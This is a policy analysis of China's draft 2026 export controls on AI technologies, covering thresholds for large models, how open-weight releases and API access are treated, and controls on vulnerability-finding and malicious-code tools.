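On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) counts 23 in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The public could comment until 15 November.

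According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, a large model would be restricted if it met any of several conditions, including training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking among the ten most capable models in the world. The withdrawn American rule used the same threshold for training operations. A model's place in the top ten depends on whose ranking officials use, and a model can drop out when competitors improve, much as it can change tiers under DeepSeek's policy.

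The source of the training data also matters. Models trained on data that China classifies as "important" would be restricted, and those trained on "core" data, a more sensitive class, would be prohibited.

China would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), which reports the commerce ministry's explanation. A ministry spokesperson said that malware technology could help people attack critical infrastructure, military systems and government networks, and could endanger everyone if it reached criminals or other non-state groups.

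The proposal is also meant to keep valuable technology in China. South Wind Window traces it partly to Manus, an AI agent company that started in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The list would make it clearer in advance which technologies a company may not move abroad in this way.

The ministry's explanation distinguishes several ways of offering a restricted model abroad:

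| Form of access | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Not an export of the model |
| Deployment on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Other local deployment abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| New open-source release | Export eligible for an automatic licence |
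| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment but not API access. The underlying test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner could therefore use a Chinese model through an API to look for flaws without anyone exporting the model, even if sending that person the weights would require a licence.

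### Whether a first release is an export

The draft exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, which does not describe an unreleased model. The ministry also lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that qualify for an automatic licence, which implies that it is an export. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the business news outlet Caixin, gives the same interpretation, with past open releases outside the controls and future ones eligible for automatic licences.

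The American and Chinese approaches differ mainly in whether a developer needs a licence to publish weights. In the United States, publishing a file normally takes it outside the export regulations, so no licence is needed. China's draft would require a licence for the first release of a restricted model, after which the published weights would be free of control.

South Wind Window calculates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is below the size threshold but ranks in the top ten. The exemption for older models would still cover it because DeepSeek has already published it under an MIT licence. The exemption would also cover Kimi K3 and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, although both have more than 2 trillion weights. Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds that size but would not be exempt.

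Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case. It is above the size threshold, and Moonshot published its weights after the ministry announced the draft. The weights of Kimi K3 were already public, but K3.1 Pro included new training. If that training made it a new technology, the exemption for Kimi K3 did not cover the first release of K3.1 Pro.

While the catalogue is in draft, an interim rule has required companies since 16 October to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports they had begun but not finished. The rule applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or passes into foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. An MIT licence lets people in every country use a model, so publishing under one plausibly counts as licensing for use abroad.

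Later events support this reading. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that on 22 October, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for overseas use. ChinaTechNews calls this an approval, but the announcement itself requires only registration and gives no grounds for the ministry to refuse.

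### A vulnerability-finding model

Suppose Camphor, a laboratory in Chengdu, wants to publish a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The model has 900 billion weights, took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and is outside the world's top ten. It used no sensitive Chinese data, so none of the general conditions for large models applies.

Camphor still has to decide whether the model is "AI-assisted vulnerability-finding technology". The term clearly fits a specialised scanner, but it is less clear whether it also covers a general programming model that can find flaws, or only the training method and software that turn such a model into a scanner. A broad reading could cover most strong programming models, while a narrow one could let Camphor publish the weights freely and withhold only its scanner from export.

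If the model can also write working attacks, Camphor could argue that a program demonstrating a flaw helps defenders test a repair. An official could reply that the same program is malicious code and that the technology is therefore prohibited, in which case a simplified licence would not help. Tencent tried to draw a similar boundary between defensive and malicious code in Hy4's training data, and GLM-5.3 showed how easily a model trained to find flaws can become good at exploiting them.

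While the interim rules last, Camphor would register on the commerce ministry's online platform if it thinks the model is on the list. It would have to identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the export. These details are easy to provide for a sale to a bank in Singapore, but anyone anywhere can download public weights and use them as they choose. DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently found acceptable answers, though the ministry cannot learn as much from registration of a public release as it would from that of an ordinary sale.

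Once the revised catalogue takes effect, Camphor would apply for a licence instead. The spokesperson promised approval for open-source releases "basically" as soon as a company files. In its explanation, the ministry does not say whether officials would test the model first, how they would treat a model whose abilities fell between finding flaws and generating malware, or what test result would lead them to refuse a licence. Camphor could therefore complete the application truthfully and receive a licence without learning whether the government considered the model safe to publish.

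If the Singapore bank wanted the restricted weights on its own servers before publication, Camphor would need a licence for that deployment and might have to wait for a review. Publishing the weights to everyone, including criminal groups, could be quicker. A slower process for private deployment makes sense if the aim is to stop a foreign rival from getting exclusive use of Chinese technology, but not if the aim is to limit misuse.

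### The incentive to publish early

Both governments' exemptions can give a company a reason to publish a model's weights before it has finished checking the model. In China, a company that publishes before the final catalogue takes effect only has to register, and its weights will already be public when the catalogue applies. Until then, the announcement seems to require only registration even for the malicious-code technology on the list, although other Chinese laws could still forbid its release. The American rule of 2025 would have created a similar incentive for a company whose foreign customers could not get a licence.

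The incentive is weaker for companies that make their money by selling access to their models, because free weights let other hosts compete with them. It is stronger for developers that already plan to publish and are deciding whether to spend another month on safety tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 both came out during the interim period, but Moonshot and Tencent had announced them as part of ordinary product launches, so the timing alone is not evidence that either company hurried.

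Ending the exemption for public technology would be worse, since scientists could then need permission to share papers that anyone can read. A government could instead keep the exemption but require a dangerous model to pass a test before it is first published. In the United States, this would require a new rule, which might face a free speech challenge. In China, officials could add a test to the licence they already plan to require.

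### Whether Beijing will restrict open weights

Rumours of restrictions circulated for months before the October draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft is much closer to the lenient end for open models, but not for private transfers of advanced technology.

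In July, Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, suggested that China might eventually find its strongest models too dangerous to release openly, as the United States had with its own. He expected hacking and biological risks to prompt the change (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that openness and security are both official aims in China and that the government has not decided how to balance them. Xi Jinping called for open source in a speech in July 2026, but his next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable. Chinese law also gives development and security equal weight.

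Webster sees several reasons for Beijing to tolerate open releases. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American models. They also help start-ups attract money and staff when chip shortages make it hard for them to serve many users themselves. The government could stop a release, so he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

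He also does not expect fear of dissidents to change their minds. Running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger, and points to the July test by the British and American institutes as a sign that this point had not yet come.

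That reassurance has weakened since December, when AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public, and found that it matched Mythos 5. Chinese hospitals and power companies are as exposed to misuse of those weights as their counterparts in other countries. If Beijing decides that the next such model is too dangerous, it may not need to ban open weights, because officials could stop granting the licence automatically.
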